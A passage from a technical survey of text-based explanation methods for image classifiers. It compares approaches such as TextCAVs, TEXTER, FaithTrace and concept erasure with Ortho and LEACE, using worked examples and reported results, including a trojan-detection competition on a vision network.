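In *Caption-Driven Explainability*, Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) put parts of the classifier directly into CLIP instead of naming its components. As an example, they trained a ResNet50 to tell handwritten fives from eights, with every five in red and every eight in green. Color and shape occupy the same pixels, so a saliency map, which marks the important pixels, can't show which of the two the network uses.

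The method feeds the same pictures to the classifier and to a CLIP model with a similar image encoder. It correlates each of the classifier's 22,720 activation maps with each of 3,840 maps in four of CLIP's layers, then replaces CLIP's maps with the classifier's best matches. Because the two networks use different scales, it converts a classifier map A to

A′ = σ_CLIP · (A − μ) / σ + μ_CLIP

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the classifier's map, and μ_CLIP and σ_CLIP are those of the map it replaces. The modified CLIP compares the pictures with captions about color and shape. To discount CLIP's own preferences, Koller and colleagues looked at how the similarities changed after the swap.

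Color dominated for the classifier trained on colored digits, and shape dominated after the researchers retrained it on gray digits. The method gave the right answer in both cases, but the test covered two digits, two colors and one type of network, and the researchers knew the answers in advance. For the gray classifier, the modified CLIP still matched some pictures to captions about color. The swap transfers at most 16.9% of the classifier's maps and leaves out its head, so it shows what information CLIP's later layers get from those maps. The classifier's head may use different information.

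### What weaker activations mean

The main advantage of examining components is that a relevant one stands out even if no phrase fits it, as the palm trees did. But a label based on the strongest activations describes only a small part of what a neuron does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off ResNet50's neurons one at a time and measured the change in accuracy and loss on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. The 100 pictures that activate a neuron most, the number CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect on average, and the top tenth of the pictures accounted for 31%.

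This matters because neurons can respond to unrelated concepts at different activation strengths. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports this for about 85% of 128 neurons. An earlier study that considered only the strongest activations put the share of neurons with unrelated meanings at 31%.

Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to activations of every strength. They tested these descriptions by using them to predict a neuron's activations on new images. For ResNet50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's labels. When they replaced the network's real activations with the predicted ones, the new descriptions scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect's labels scored 0.02, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always using the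 neuron's average activation. Even the better method leaves most of what these neurons do unexplained.

Naming a neuron after what it responds to most strongly could mislead an audit. For example, ResNet50's neuron 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower strengths it responds to dogs and similar animals. SemanticLens would name it after the snow. If the neuron contributed to the prediction "husky" while responding weakly, the audit would report that the model relies on snow, although the neuron might be responding to the dog.

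## Measuring whether a concept influences the prediction

A high concept score means that the concept can be read from the embedding, but the head may not use it. For example, an encoder may represent both a bird's plumage and the seeds on the ground, while the head gives weight only to the plumage. Changing the head would not change the concept scores, because the aligner's only input is the embedding.

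*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* gives the example of a photograph of a brambling, a finch with orange plumage on its breast. Methods that rank phrases by similarity explained the prediction with "feeding on ground" and "birdseed". A method that ranks phrases by their influence on the class score chose "orange mottled plumage". If most of the training pictures of bramblings were taken at bird feeders, "birdseed" could be correct, even though the plumage sounds like a better reason. Only a measurement that includes the head can show which concept influenced the prediction.

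In *TextCAM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the difference with computer-drawn red or blue cubes and balls. They trained two linear heads on the same encoder, one for shape and one for color. Saliency maps for the two heads were nearly identical, since both highlighted the object. TextCAM gives each of the encoder's channels a direction in CLIP's space, then adds up these directions, weighting each by how active its channel is and how much that channel matters to the class. On 100 new pictures per head, the word that best matched this sum was always the shape for the shape head and the color for the color head. The test was easy, with only six words to choose from, but a ranking by similarity alone would give both heads the same word and could be right for at most one of them.

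### TextCAVs: the derivative along a phrase

Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, kept the derivative from TCAV but replaced the example pictures with a phrase. They train two linear maps, h from CLIP's space to the classifier's and g in the opposite direction. For a picture with the embedding x in CLIP and z in the classifier, training reduces

‖h(x) − z‖² + ‖g(z) − x‖²

This error can't be computed for a sentence, because the classifier has no embedding for it. Nicolson and colleagues therefore add a round trip, which sends a text embedding y through both maps and measures how far it ends up from where it started:

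‖g(h(y)) − y‖

They do the same for image embeddings. The round trip makes h less likely to lose the differences between phrases. It does not guarantee that h maps "wheels" to the classifier's own direction for wheels, since g could undo an error in h.

The concept vector for a phrase with text embedding c is v = h(c). As in TCAV, the sensitivity S is the derivative of the class score along v. For a linear head, S is the same for every image. Once the maps exist, testing another phrase takes one pass through the text encoder and no images. The modality gap does little harm here, because an offset shared by all phrases adds the same amount to every S for a given class and so doesn't change how the phrases rank.

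*Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2025) also connects text to the classifier's head by learning how the text embeddings of class names relate to its weights for those classes.

Nicolson and colleagues first tried TextCAVs on an ordinary ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using concepts from a language model. The top concepts for "bullfrog" included "green frog", "boreal toad" and "snapping turtle", and those for "cellphone" included "mp3 player" and "memory card". They take this as a sign that the explanations are reliable. However, most of the listed concepts are the class itself or its close relatives, so the lists show that the map gets the class right but little about which features the network uses to recognize it.

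### Faults that TextCAVs found

The chest X-ray experiment is more informative because Nicolson and colleagues deliberately biased the training data of one network. They first trained a ResNet50 on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays with doctors' reports, to recognize four conditions and normal X-rays. Before training a second network, they removed all patients who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung or part of one) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so every remaining patient with atelectasis had a device.

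The concepts were 5,000 sentences from the reports, which BiomedCLIP, a medical model of CLIP's type, turned into embeddings. The researchers ranked the sentences for each class and labeled the top 50 by hand:

| Top 50 sentences for atelectasis | Ordinary network | Biased network |
|---|---|---|
| Related to atelectasis | 56% | 4% |
| Related to support devices | 26% | 88% |

The highest-ranked sentence for the biased network was "ET and NG tubes positioned appropriately." Testing only on pictures with the same bias could have missed the fault, because the biased network's AUROC for atelectasis on those pictures was 0.81, higher than the ordinary network's 0.73 on normal test pictures. On the normal pictures, the biased network's AUROC was 0.68.

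The 26% for the ordinary network is harder to interpret. That network may also rely on devices to some extent, or the sentences may be noise. Nicolson and colleagues name three possible sources of irrelevant sentences, but could not tell which was responsible: unexpected features that the network really uses, errors in the map h, and noise in the gradient. The biased network's fault stands out even without a comparison, because at least 76% of the top sentences for each of the other classes were relevant.

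An earlier test had answers that the participants didn't know. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report on a contest to find trojans, which are faults that someone has deliberately trained into a network. In this ImageNet network, a particular object in a picture could trigger an unrelated class. The organizers kept four of the triggers secret:

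| Secret trigger | Class it triggers | How often it works |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% |

Nicolson used TextCAVs to name all four secret triggers, which only one of the other four entries also managed. This is good evidence that the derivative can find real dependencies, including a trigger that works less than a fifth of the time. Nicolson's automated version ranked concepts by how much more sensitive the altered network was to them than an ordinary ImageNet network was. This comparison removes concepts that naturally belong to a class, but someone debugging a real classifier seldom has a fault-free copy to compare it with. All four triggers were also common objects with short names. Triggers based on style, such as a wood-grain texture over the whole picture, were still hard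 to find with the competition's methods.

### TEXTER: describing the features behind a decision

TEXTER, introduced in December 2025 in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, still ranks phrases by similarity. But it compares them with an artificial picture of the features that mattered for the decision, instead of with the original photograph. It works as follows:

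1. It computes how much each neuron contributes to the class score, using integrated gradients. This method multiplies the neuron's activation by the average derivative of the score along the straight line from an all-zero embedding to the real one. With a linear head, the result is simply activation times weight, so an activation of 2 with a weight of 3 contributes 6.
2. It selects the six neurons with the largest contributions.
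3. Starting from an artificial picture, it adjusts the picture to make these six neurons as active as possible, while keeping it similar to natural images in some statistical respects. The result is the concept image.
4. It passes six crops of the concept image through the classifier's encoder and the aligner, and picks the phrases with the highest average similarity.

The phrases come from a bank of 130 for each prediction. A language model writes 100 from the class name alone, and a generative vision-language model writes the other 30 from the class name and the picture.

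For a photograph of a cat, text-to-concept's explanation was "cushions" and TEXTER's was "whisker spots". In a photograph with several objects, text-to-concept explained the prediction "person" with "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel", while TEXTER used "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression". TEXTER can also explain a class that the model did not predict. When a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, the phrases for "stick insect" included "slender antennae", which suggests that the classifier confused twigs in the background with parts of an insect.

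To check the concept images, the researchers passed them back through the classifiers. ResNet50 assigned 92% of them to the class it had predicted for the original photograph, but a vision transformer did so for only 11%. After the researchers split the transformer's embedding into sparse components with an autoencoder, the figure rose to 99%. The check is necessary but not very demanding, because an image made to activate the neurons that favor a class will usually be assigned to that class.

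Which method's phrases scored best depended on the pictures used for comparison. On every classifier, TEXTER scored best when the researchers measured how well the phrases fitted TEXTER's own concept images, but text-to-concept scored best when they used the original ImageNet photographs. Each method thus did best on the kind of picture from which it had chosen its phrases. The researchers acknowledge that such measures do not directly test whether a phrase names what caused the decision.

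They also ran a test that depends less on this choice. They used a segmentation model to mark the region that each phrase described, then gradually inserted that region into a blank picture or deleted it from the original. The regions for TEXTER's phrases affected the predictions most for all five classifiers, but the advantage was sometimes small. For ResNet50, the average class score during insertion was 0.490 with TEXTER's phrases, 0.481 with text-to-concept's and 0.482 with random phrases from the bank. The test also can't distinguish "cat body" from "striped pattern" if both cover the same pixels.

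### FaithTrace: turning the embedding toward a phrase

FaithTrace (May 2026), from the same researchers, measures influence instead of similarity. It shifts the classifier's embedding slightly in the direction that increases its similarity to a phrase, then measures how the class score changes.

Let z be the classifier's embedding, t = Wz + b the mapped embedding, and c the phrase's text embedding, scaled to length 1. Their similarity is

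s = (t · c) / ‖t‖

The derivative of s with respect to t is (c − s · t/‖t‖) / ‖t‖. The subtraction removes the part of c that points along t, which would change only the length of t and not the similarity. Because t depends on z through W, the chain rule gives the direction in the classifier's own space:

v = Wᵀ (c − s · t/‖t‖) / ‖t‖

The influence of the phrase is the derivative of the class score along v, after scaling v to length 1:

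influence = ∇(class score) · v / ‖v‖

In a toy example, the embedding of a brambling photograph is z = (1, 2, 1), and the aligner only adds 1 to the first number, so t = (2, 2, 1), which has length 3. "Birdseed" has the text embedding (1, 0, 0) and "orange plumage" has (0, 0, 1). The head's weights for "brambling" are (0, 0, 1), so the class score depends only on the third number.

| Phrase | Similarity | Direction, scaled to length 1 | Influence |
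|---|---|---|---|
| Birdseed | 0.67 | (0.75, −0.60, −0.30) | −0.30 |
| Orange plumage | 0.33 | (−0.24, −0.24, 0.94) | 0.94 |

"Birdseed" ranks above "orange plumage" by similarity but below it by influence. The influence of "birdseed" is negative even though the head gives it a weight of zero. Turning the embedding toward birdseed also turns it away from plumage, which lowers the score. A negative influence therefore doesn't mean the classifier treats a concept as evidence against the class. TextCAVs, which tests the concept's vector by itself, would give "birdseed" a sensitivity of 0 here.

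### How often the descriptions pushed the wrong way

*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* compares four ways of choosing phrases from the same kind of bank that TEXTER uses. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the researchers counted how often the top phrase had a negative influence on the predicted class:

| Classifier | Random phrase | Text-to-concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
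|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.0% | 43.8% | 30.9% | 3.7% |
| ResNet50 | 85.5% | 39.0% | 25.4% | 3.6% |
| ResNet50, encoder trained without labels | 76.7% | 35.4% | 29.9% | 2.3% |
| Vision transformer | 62.1% | 42.1% | 27.4% | 0.7% |
| Vision transformer, encoder trained without labels | 78.7% | 48.7% | 62.5% | 4.2% |

The text-to-concept results support the objection to similarity. For ResNet18, the method's best phrase lowered the class score in more than 40% of cases. TEXTER usually did better, but not on the last transformer.

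FaithTrace's figures in the table are weak evidence of its quality, because it selects the phrase with the largest influence and the table measures influence. Its top phrase can have a negative influence only if every phrase in the bank does, so the 3.7% is the share of pictures for which no phrase had a positive influence.

The high rates for random phrases are also odd, since the bank contains only phrases meant to suit the class. One explanation, based on the toy example, is that turning toward a concept the head doesn't use means turning away from concepts it does use. The modality gap may also contribute. FaithTrace does not center the embeddings, so every phrase's direction includes a move toward the text cone. If that move lowers the class score, it can make a relevant phrase's influence negative. The ranking of phrases by influence is probably more reliable than the sign of their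 influence.

The researchers added a second measure that uses larger steps, from 1% to 32% of the embedding's length. It tracks the classifier's confidence, which they compute from m, the lead of the predicted class over its strongest rival:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

If a phrase is good, the classifier's confidence should rise when the embedding moves toward the phrase and fall when it moves away. FaithTrace scored best on all five classifiers. This measure still favors FaithTrace because the steps follow the same direction v, but it includes the rival classes, which the influence score leaves out.

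For the ResNet50 with an encoder trained without labels, TEXTER's top three phrases had a positive influence on average, yet moving toward them lowered the model's confidence in the class. With a linear head, the class score rises steadily along a direction of positive influence, so another class's score must have risen faster. For example, "orange plumage" might raise the score for "brambling" but raise the score for "robin" more.

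Moving away from a phrase is a weaker test, because a large step in almost any direction makes some rival class more likely. Moving away from random phrases lowered the average confidence on all five classifiers, and moving toward them lowered it on four.

The effects were also small. For the ordinary ResNet50, moving toward FaithTrace's top three phrases raised the confidence by an average of about half a percentage point per step. One likely reason is that the confidence was already close to 1 for many pictures.

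### Evidence that does not depend on the influence score

FaithTrace checked whether a direction matches its phrase by generating pictures whose embeddings lay far along that direction. The picture for "perched on rock" showed rock-like textures, and the one for "vibrant blue plumage" showed blue, feathery shapes. These examples support the match between directions and phrases but do not show that the classifier relies on the directions.

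When a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, similarity-based methods explained the error with "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", while FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat". Most of the training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands, so a spurious association between the background and the species is a plausible cause. Replacing the background in the photograph would test this directly.

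*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Lateef and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind for a related method, on generative vision-language models instead of classifiers. CLIP scores a set of pictures against up to tens of thousands of words. For each word, a linear regression finds the direction in the model's activations that best predicts CLIP's scores. The method then averages the derivative of the answer's log-probability along that direction.

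The researchers trained models on simple drawings in which features such as color or shape correlated with the label to varying degrees, then changed the features and measured the effect on the models' predictions. The method's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with these effects. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features, but there was no significant positive correlation for the other two, left versus right and top versus bottom. The right words for a feature were not always obvious. "Empty" and "filled" did not work for hollow and solid shapes, so the researchers used "loops" and "spots".

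Another experiment separated influence from correlation. In the training pictures, a feature usually appeared with one of two labels, so the model learned to count it as evidence against the other. In the analysis pictures, the feature appeared with that other label. The derivative had the correct sign in 92% of 60 cases. A method that only compared CLIP's scores with the model's answers was correct in 18%, because its results reflected the pattern in the analysis pictures. When the analysis pictures resembled the training pictures, both methods worked well.

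Janizek and colleagues then studied a model that judged whether skin lesions were malignant. Two of the concepts that raised the probability of "malignant" were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", which are small bleeds under the skin. But the pictures that best matched these concepts showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. The ink concepts mattered for darker skin whether or not the prompt included worked examples, but for lighter skin only when it had none. Adding colored dots to generated pictures of skin changed the model's answers in the same pattern. The derivative had revealed a real shortcut, but the concept names from CLIP were wrong, so a person still had to look at the pictures to identify the ink.

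### Large changes and combined concepts

A derivative measures the effect of a very small change, and its size can depend on how confident the model is. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) shows this for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. The loss's derivative with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability of that class. At a probability of 0.6 the derivative is −0.4, and at 0.999 it is −0.001, so a concept that the model relies on heavily can seem unimportant in a picture it classifies with high confidence. Log-probabilities, which Janizek and colleagues use, behave the same way. TextCAVs and FaithTrace avoid this by using the class score before it is converted into a probability.

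With a linear head, the derivative of the class score gives the exact change in that score for a step of any size, but the prediction also depends on the other classes' scores. Suppose "wolf" leads "husky" by 1.5, and snow and pine trees each contribute 1 to that lead. Removing either one leaves "wolf" ahead by 0.5, while removing both puts "husky" ahead by 0.5. The derivatives correctly give the two concepts equal importance, but a list of single concepts doesn't show that the "wolf" prediction depends on having at least one of them.

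When the method is applied to an earlier layer, with nonlinear layers after it, even the derivatives of the class score can miss such a pair. Suppose the score is the smaller of 1 and snow + trees, and a picture has a value of 1 for both concepts. Slightly reducing either one leaves the score at 1, so both derivatives are 0, but removing both would lower the score to 0.

One alternative is to make large changes to the picture itself. *GIFT* generates altered versions of many pictures to find out what changes a classifier's decision, and uses vision-language models to describe the differences in words. Another alternative is to remove several concepts from the embedding at once and check whether the prediction stays the same.

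## Erasing concepts to find minimal explanations

In May 2026, Canizales and colleagues published a method that erases concepts from a picture's embedding to find two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when the method erases all the others. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. A set is minimal if no smaller set within it has the same effect, so one picture can have many explanations of different sizes.

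In the example where "wolf" stays ahead as long as either snow or trees remain, {snow} and {trees} are both abductive explanations, and {snow, trees} is the only contrastive explanation. If erasing either one were enough to put "husky" ahead, {snow} and {trees} would both be contrastive explanations, and {snow, trees} would be the only abductive explanation.

In symbols, let z be the embedding, k the original prediction, and erase(z, E) the embedding after erasing a set of concepts E. A set X is abductive if it is a minimal set for which

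head(erase(z, E)) = k for every E that contains no concept from X

and contrastive if it is a minimal set for which

head(erase(z, E)) ≠ k for some E that contains only concepts from X

Both definitions come from research on formal explanations, which had applied them to input features such as pixels. A set of pixels often means little to a person, and the necessary proofs are slow for large networks. With concepts, each test takes four steps:

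1. The encoder produces the picture's embedding, and the aligner maps it into CLIP's space, where mean-centering follows.
2. An erasure method removes the chosen concepts.
3. A second affine map, fitted in the opposite direction, takes the edited embedding back to the classifier's space.
4. The classifier's head makes a prediction from it.

### Three ways to erase a concept

Canizales and colleagues introduced an erasure method called Ortho. It finds the embedding closest to the original in which each erased concept has a score of zero and every other concept keeps its score. The scores here are dot products, not cosine similarities. If x is the embedding in CLIP's space, C a table with the concept vectors as its columns, and s the list of desired scores, the new embedding is

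r = x − C G⁺ (Cᵀx − s), where G = CᵀC

The bracket contains the amount to remove from each score. G contains the dot products between the concept vectors, and its inverse (or pseudoinverse) G⁺ corrects for their overlap.

For example, let "wheels" have the vector (1, 0, 0) and "metallic" the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.6. A truck picture has the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6). To erase "wheels", the method has to remove 0.8 from the first score and nothing from the second, so the bracket is (0.8, 0). Multiplying by G⁺ gives (1.25, −0.75). The method therefore subtracts 1.25 times the "wheels" vector and adds 0.75 times the "metallic" vector:

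| Method | Embedding | "wheels" | "metallic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Subtracting 0.8 times "wheels" | (0, 0, 0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| Ortho | (0, 0.6, 0.6) | 0 | 0.48 |

Simple subtraction would erase "metallic" as well. Ortho preserves it, but must change the second position from 0 to 0.6. The more two concepts overlap, the larger the edit. If their cosine similarity is ρ, the edit's length is the erased score divided by √(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 times the score in this example and 2.3 times for ρ = 0.9. A large edit may produce an embedding unlike any real picture's.

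Another option is to set the weights of the erased concepts to zero in SpLiCE's decomposition, but their scores may not drop to zero. If "wheels" loses its weight but "metallic" keeps a weight of 0.5, the new embedding still has a "wheels" score of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The third option is LEACE, which learns what to remove from examples. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear classifiers cannot detect a concept better than a constant guess if and only if the embeddings with the concept and those without it have the same average. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. For a single concept, its formula simplifies to

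r = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the two averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the embeddings vary together. Every embedding moves along δ. The fraction determines how far, and Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which embeddings vary a lot anyway.

LEACE requires labels showing which pictures contain the concept. Canizales and colleagues describe these labels as human-assigned, but RIVAL10 has such labels for only 18 attributes, and their vocabularies contain up to 300 words. Some concepts also have no natural absent state. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark of concept explanations for language models, uses LEACE for medical symptoms, which a patient can lack, but not for gender or occupation. "Brown", which Canizales and colleagues erased from pictures of fields, raises the same problem,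 because a field that isn't brown has some other color.

### Monotonicity

By the strict definition, {snow} is an abductive explanation only if the prediction stays the same whichever other concepts are erased. For a set of ten concepts from a vocabulary of 300, that means checking 2²⁹⁰ combinations. Canizales and colleagues avoid these checks by assuming that the head is monotonic, which means that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original class. They then need to run the head only once, with everything except snow erased. If the prediction is still "wolf", it must also be "wolf" when only some of those concepts are erased.

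The assumption fails when a concept counts against the class. Suppose the wolf wears a collar, which strongly raises the head's score for "husky". Keeping only the snow might preserve the prediction "wolf", but adding the collar back would change it to "husky".

To find out how often this happens, the researchers took up to 50 of the most widely shared explanations for each group of pictures, with five pictures per explanation. They added ten random concepts to each set, one at a time, repeating the check each time. For abductive explanations, the check still succeeded in 52.5% to 99.1% of cases, depending on the group. The lowest figure was for a ResNet18 that misclassified rivers as annual crops, and the highest was for a VGG19 that misclassified lakes as pasture.

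A single failure shows that a set does not meet the strict definition. Canizales and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the results as approximately correct. Most of the abductive explanations therefore show only that the prediction stayed the same when the method kept the explanation's concepts and erased all the others.

For contrastive explanations, the check succeeded in 72.0% to 93.9% of cases, but failures matter less. Canizales and colleagues prove that testing only the erasure of the whole set identifies the same minimal sets as the full definition. If erasing only part of a set changes the prediction, that part is a smaller contrastive set, so the larger one was not minimal. However, the proof assumes that the search checks every smaller set. Two of their search algorithms instead try dropping one concept at a time. Without monotonicity, they can stop too early, for example if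 erasing {snow} or {snow, trees, fur} changes the prediction but erasing any two of the three does not. Erasing the resulting set still changes the prediction, but the set may be larger than necessary.

### Searching through the combinations

A vocabulary of 300 concepts has 2³⁰⁰ subsets. The simplest algorithm, NaiveEnum, tests single concepts and then pairs, at most 45,150 candidates per picture, so it misses every explanation with three or more concepts.

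XpEnum searches for larger sets using a relationship between the two kinds of explanation, which Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues established in *From contrastive to abductive explanations and back again*. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, meaning a minimal set that shares at least one concept with each of them. The reverse also holds. An abductive and a contrastive explanation must overlap because, if they shared no concept, erasing the contrastive set would have to change the prediction, but the prediction would also have to stay the same because the abductive set remained intact.

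For example, suppose that snow is worth 2 points and trees and fur 1 point each, and that the head predicts "wolf" if the remaining concepts are worth at least 2 points. XpEnum could proceed as follows:

1. It starts by keeping nothing. With 0 points, the prediction changes, so {snow, trees, fur} is a contrastive set. It shrinks to {snow, fur}, because erasing these two already leaves only 1 point.
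2. The next candidate must contain snow or fur. Keeping only snow gives 2 points, so {snow} is an abductive explanation.
3. Further candidates must not include snow, because they would not be minimal. Keeping only fur gives 1 point, so erasing {snow, trees} changes the prediction. This set can't shrink and is a second contrastive explanation.
4. A new candidate must now share a concept with {snow, fur} and with {snow, trees}, without using snow. The only one is {trees, fur}. It gives 2 points and is the second abductive explanation.
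5. No candidates remain, so the search is complete.

With hundreds of concepts, the search rarely finishes, and Canizales and colleagues stopped it after 250 rounds per picture. As a result, it may find an explanation for one picture but miss the same one for another. Their third algorithm, XpSatEnum, collects the explanations found for any picture in a group and tests each one on all the other pictures in the group.

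XpEnum took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 pictures with Ortho or SpLiCE. With LEACE, it often exceeded the 10-hour limit without finding any abductive explanations, because each new combination of concepts requires a new transformation.

### Five classifiers and thousands of explanations

Canizales and colleagues studied image classifiers on two datasets, RIVAL10 and EuroSAT, which has 27,000 satellite pictures in ten classes of land, such as annual crops, rivers and highways. They used CLIP as a zero-shot classifier on both datasets, and a separate version of ResNet18 and of VGG19 for each. They explained behaviors, such as "deer that the model recognizes" or "trucks that it mistakes for something else", rather than single pictures. They used up to 700 pictures for each behavior, though there were usually fewer than 100 for a type of mistake.

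The researchers chose the size of the vocabulary by erasing every concept in it and counting how many predictions changed. If a prediction doesn't change, the vocabulary can't explain it. For CLIP on RIVAL10, erasing 50 concepts changed 87.5% of the predictions with LEACE, but fewer than half with Ortho or SpLiCE. Erasing 150 concepts changed at least 75% with all three methods. They settled on 150 concepts for CLIP, 300 for ResNet18 and 200 for VGG19. If they had picked the concepts by their frequency in captions instead of their average scores, CLIP would have needed 650 to reach 75%.

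Passing the test is a useful minimum requirement, but it doesn't show that the words are the right ones. The vectors of 300 concepts can span 300 of the 512 dimensions in CLIP's space, and removing that many dimensions might change most predictions even if the vectors were random.

A picture often had hundreds of explanations. With Ortho and XpSatEnum, a picture of a car that ResNet18 recognized had 548 abductive explanations on average, and a picture of a lake that VGG19 mistook for pasture had more than 10,000. But a few explanations were usually enough to account for all the pictures showing a given behavior. For each of the four behaviors the researchers examined most closely, at least one erasure method needed no more than five, and the next best needed no more than ten. These figures leave out pictures whose prediction stayed the same even after the whole vocabulary was erased. For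 CLIP, these could be as many as a quarter of the pictures with a single erasure method.

Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more pictures than longer ones, which is convenient for readers. This is partly because two pictures are less likely to share exactly the same five concepts than the same one. When the researchers randomly split the pictures of a behavior into two halves, the most common explanations were mostly the same in both. These explanations therefore don't depend on particular pictures, although a systematic error in the mapping or the erasure would also appear in both halves.

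### From taxis to fairies

Each concept in an explanation has a sign, which is positive if the picture scores above the average for the concept and negative if it scores below. Erasing a negative concept therefore raises its score to zero. These are some of the explanations that applied to the most pictures:

| Correct prediction | Classifier | Explanation | Kind and erasure method | Share of pictures |
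|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | ResNet18 | flight (−) | Abductive, Ortho | 88% |
| Car | ResNet18 | wheel (+), barrier (−) | Contrastive, LEACE | 89% |
| Frog | CLIP | reptile (+) | Abductive, Ortho | 94% |
| Cat | VGG19 | milk (+) | Abductive, Ortho | 57% |
| Annual crops | ResNet18 | tennis (+) | Contrastive, Ortho | 100% |
| Annual crops | VGG19 | modest (+) | Abductive, Ortho | 96% |

Some of these make sense. A car picture is less related to flight than the average RIVAL10 picture, which helps to separate cars from planes and birds. "Taxi" and "civic" were also common for cars, "civic" presumably because of the Honda Civic. Like "reptile" for a frog, these words are too close to the class to be informative, but the vocabulary filter did not remove them.

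Other explanations are hard to interpret. "Memorial", "jacket" and "ghost" each applied to more than 85% of the images of annual crops that VGG19 recognized. When CLIP was the classifier, "fairy" and "coal" were among the top five explanations for annual crops. Canizales and colleagues suggest that VGG19's explanations may be less plausible because its embeddings map poorly to CLIP's, but that can hardly explain "fairy", which came from classifying with CLIP itself. More likely, few captions in CLIP's training data describe fields seen from above, so the vector for an unrelated word may happen to point in a direction that separates crops from other land.

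To measure how plausible all the explanations were, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, sort each vocabulary into relevant and irrelevant concepts for each behavior. An explanation counted as fully plausible if all its positive concepts were relevant and all its negative ones were irrelevant. Plausible explanations outnumbered implausible ones, but many explanations were mixed.

The standard was lenient, however. The instructions counted a concept as relevant if it "provides useful information about the class" and gave "wet" for ships as an example. This standard accepts some spurious features, so the share of plausible explanations doesn't measure how often a classifier relies on the object rather than its surroundings.

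Canizales and colleagues also read some pairs of concepts as a sign that a classifier distinguishes between the meanings of a word. For ships, one common explanation was "bay" (+) with "velvet" (−). They suggest that the negative "velvet" rules out "bay" as the color of a horse. A simpler reading is that both scores help separate ships from animals and that in some pictures neither is enough alone.

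### What survives the trip back

Canizales and colleagues call their explanations causal because they change the embedding and observe how the prediction changes. But for a changed prediction to show that the classifier relies on wheels, the edit must have removed the information about wheels and little else.

The researchers tested this with a separate measure that doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. They trained a linear regression on the classifier's own embeddings to output 1 for pictures with a concept and 0 for pictures without it. In one test, pictures with wheels scored 0.92 on average. After the researchers mapped the embeddings to CLIP's space, erased "wheels" and mapped them back, the average score was still 0.79. Erasing "ears" instead lowered the wheels score to 0.84, so erasing an unrelated concept reduced the score more than half as much as erasing "wheels" did.

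A similar test for "horns" separates the effect of the two maps from that of the erasure:

| Classifier | Original score for "horns" | Mapped to CLIP and back | Same, with "horns" erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

For VGG19, the maps alone lowered the score more than the erasure did. They also raised the score for "wings" on the same pictures from 0.00 to 0.33, so the classifier's head received embeddings in which horns and wings were almost equally present. This is again probably because VGG19's embeddings have 4,096 numbers, eight times as many as CLIP's.

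Canizales and colleagues report that all their checks succeeded, but the criteria were weak. One required only that a concept's score fall, by any amount, after the concept was erased. The other two limited how much the maps could change a score and how much erasing one concept could affect another, but the researchers set these limits based on the results, so a 65% change in one of ResNet18's scores counted as a success.

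The regression may also overestimate how much of the wheel concept remains after the erasure. Like other concept vectors trained on pictures, it may have learned to detect roads or car bodies along with wheels, and these should remain in the edited embedding. But if the wheels are still largely present too, something else in the edit must have caused any change in the prediction.

The return map could be better. Canizales and colleagues also tried inverting the aligner mathematically, but this worked far worse, and erasing "wheels" raised the wheels score to 10.6. If an aligner shrinks a direction to a hundredth of its length, its inverse stretches that direction a hundredfold, along with any error there. *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) trains small neural networks as the two maps for an earlier method, CounTEX.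 It then jointly adjusts both networks using a round-trip penalty like that of TextCAVs, except that the trip starts and ends in the classifier's space. CounTEX adds and subtracts concepts in different amounts until the classifier predicts a class the user has chosen.

### Concepts that come with the class

Even with perfect maps, erasing a concept can remove information about the class. Suppose a dataset has 100 cars and 100 deer, and wheels are visible on 90 of the cars. The pictures with wheels are all cars, while 100 of the 110 without wheels are deer. LEACE removes the difference between the averages of these two groups, which is mostly the difference between cars and deer. Erasing "wheels" could therefore change the prediction of a classifier that recognizes cars by their headlights and never used wheels.

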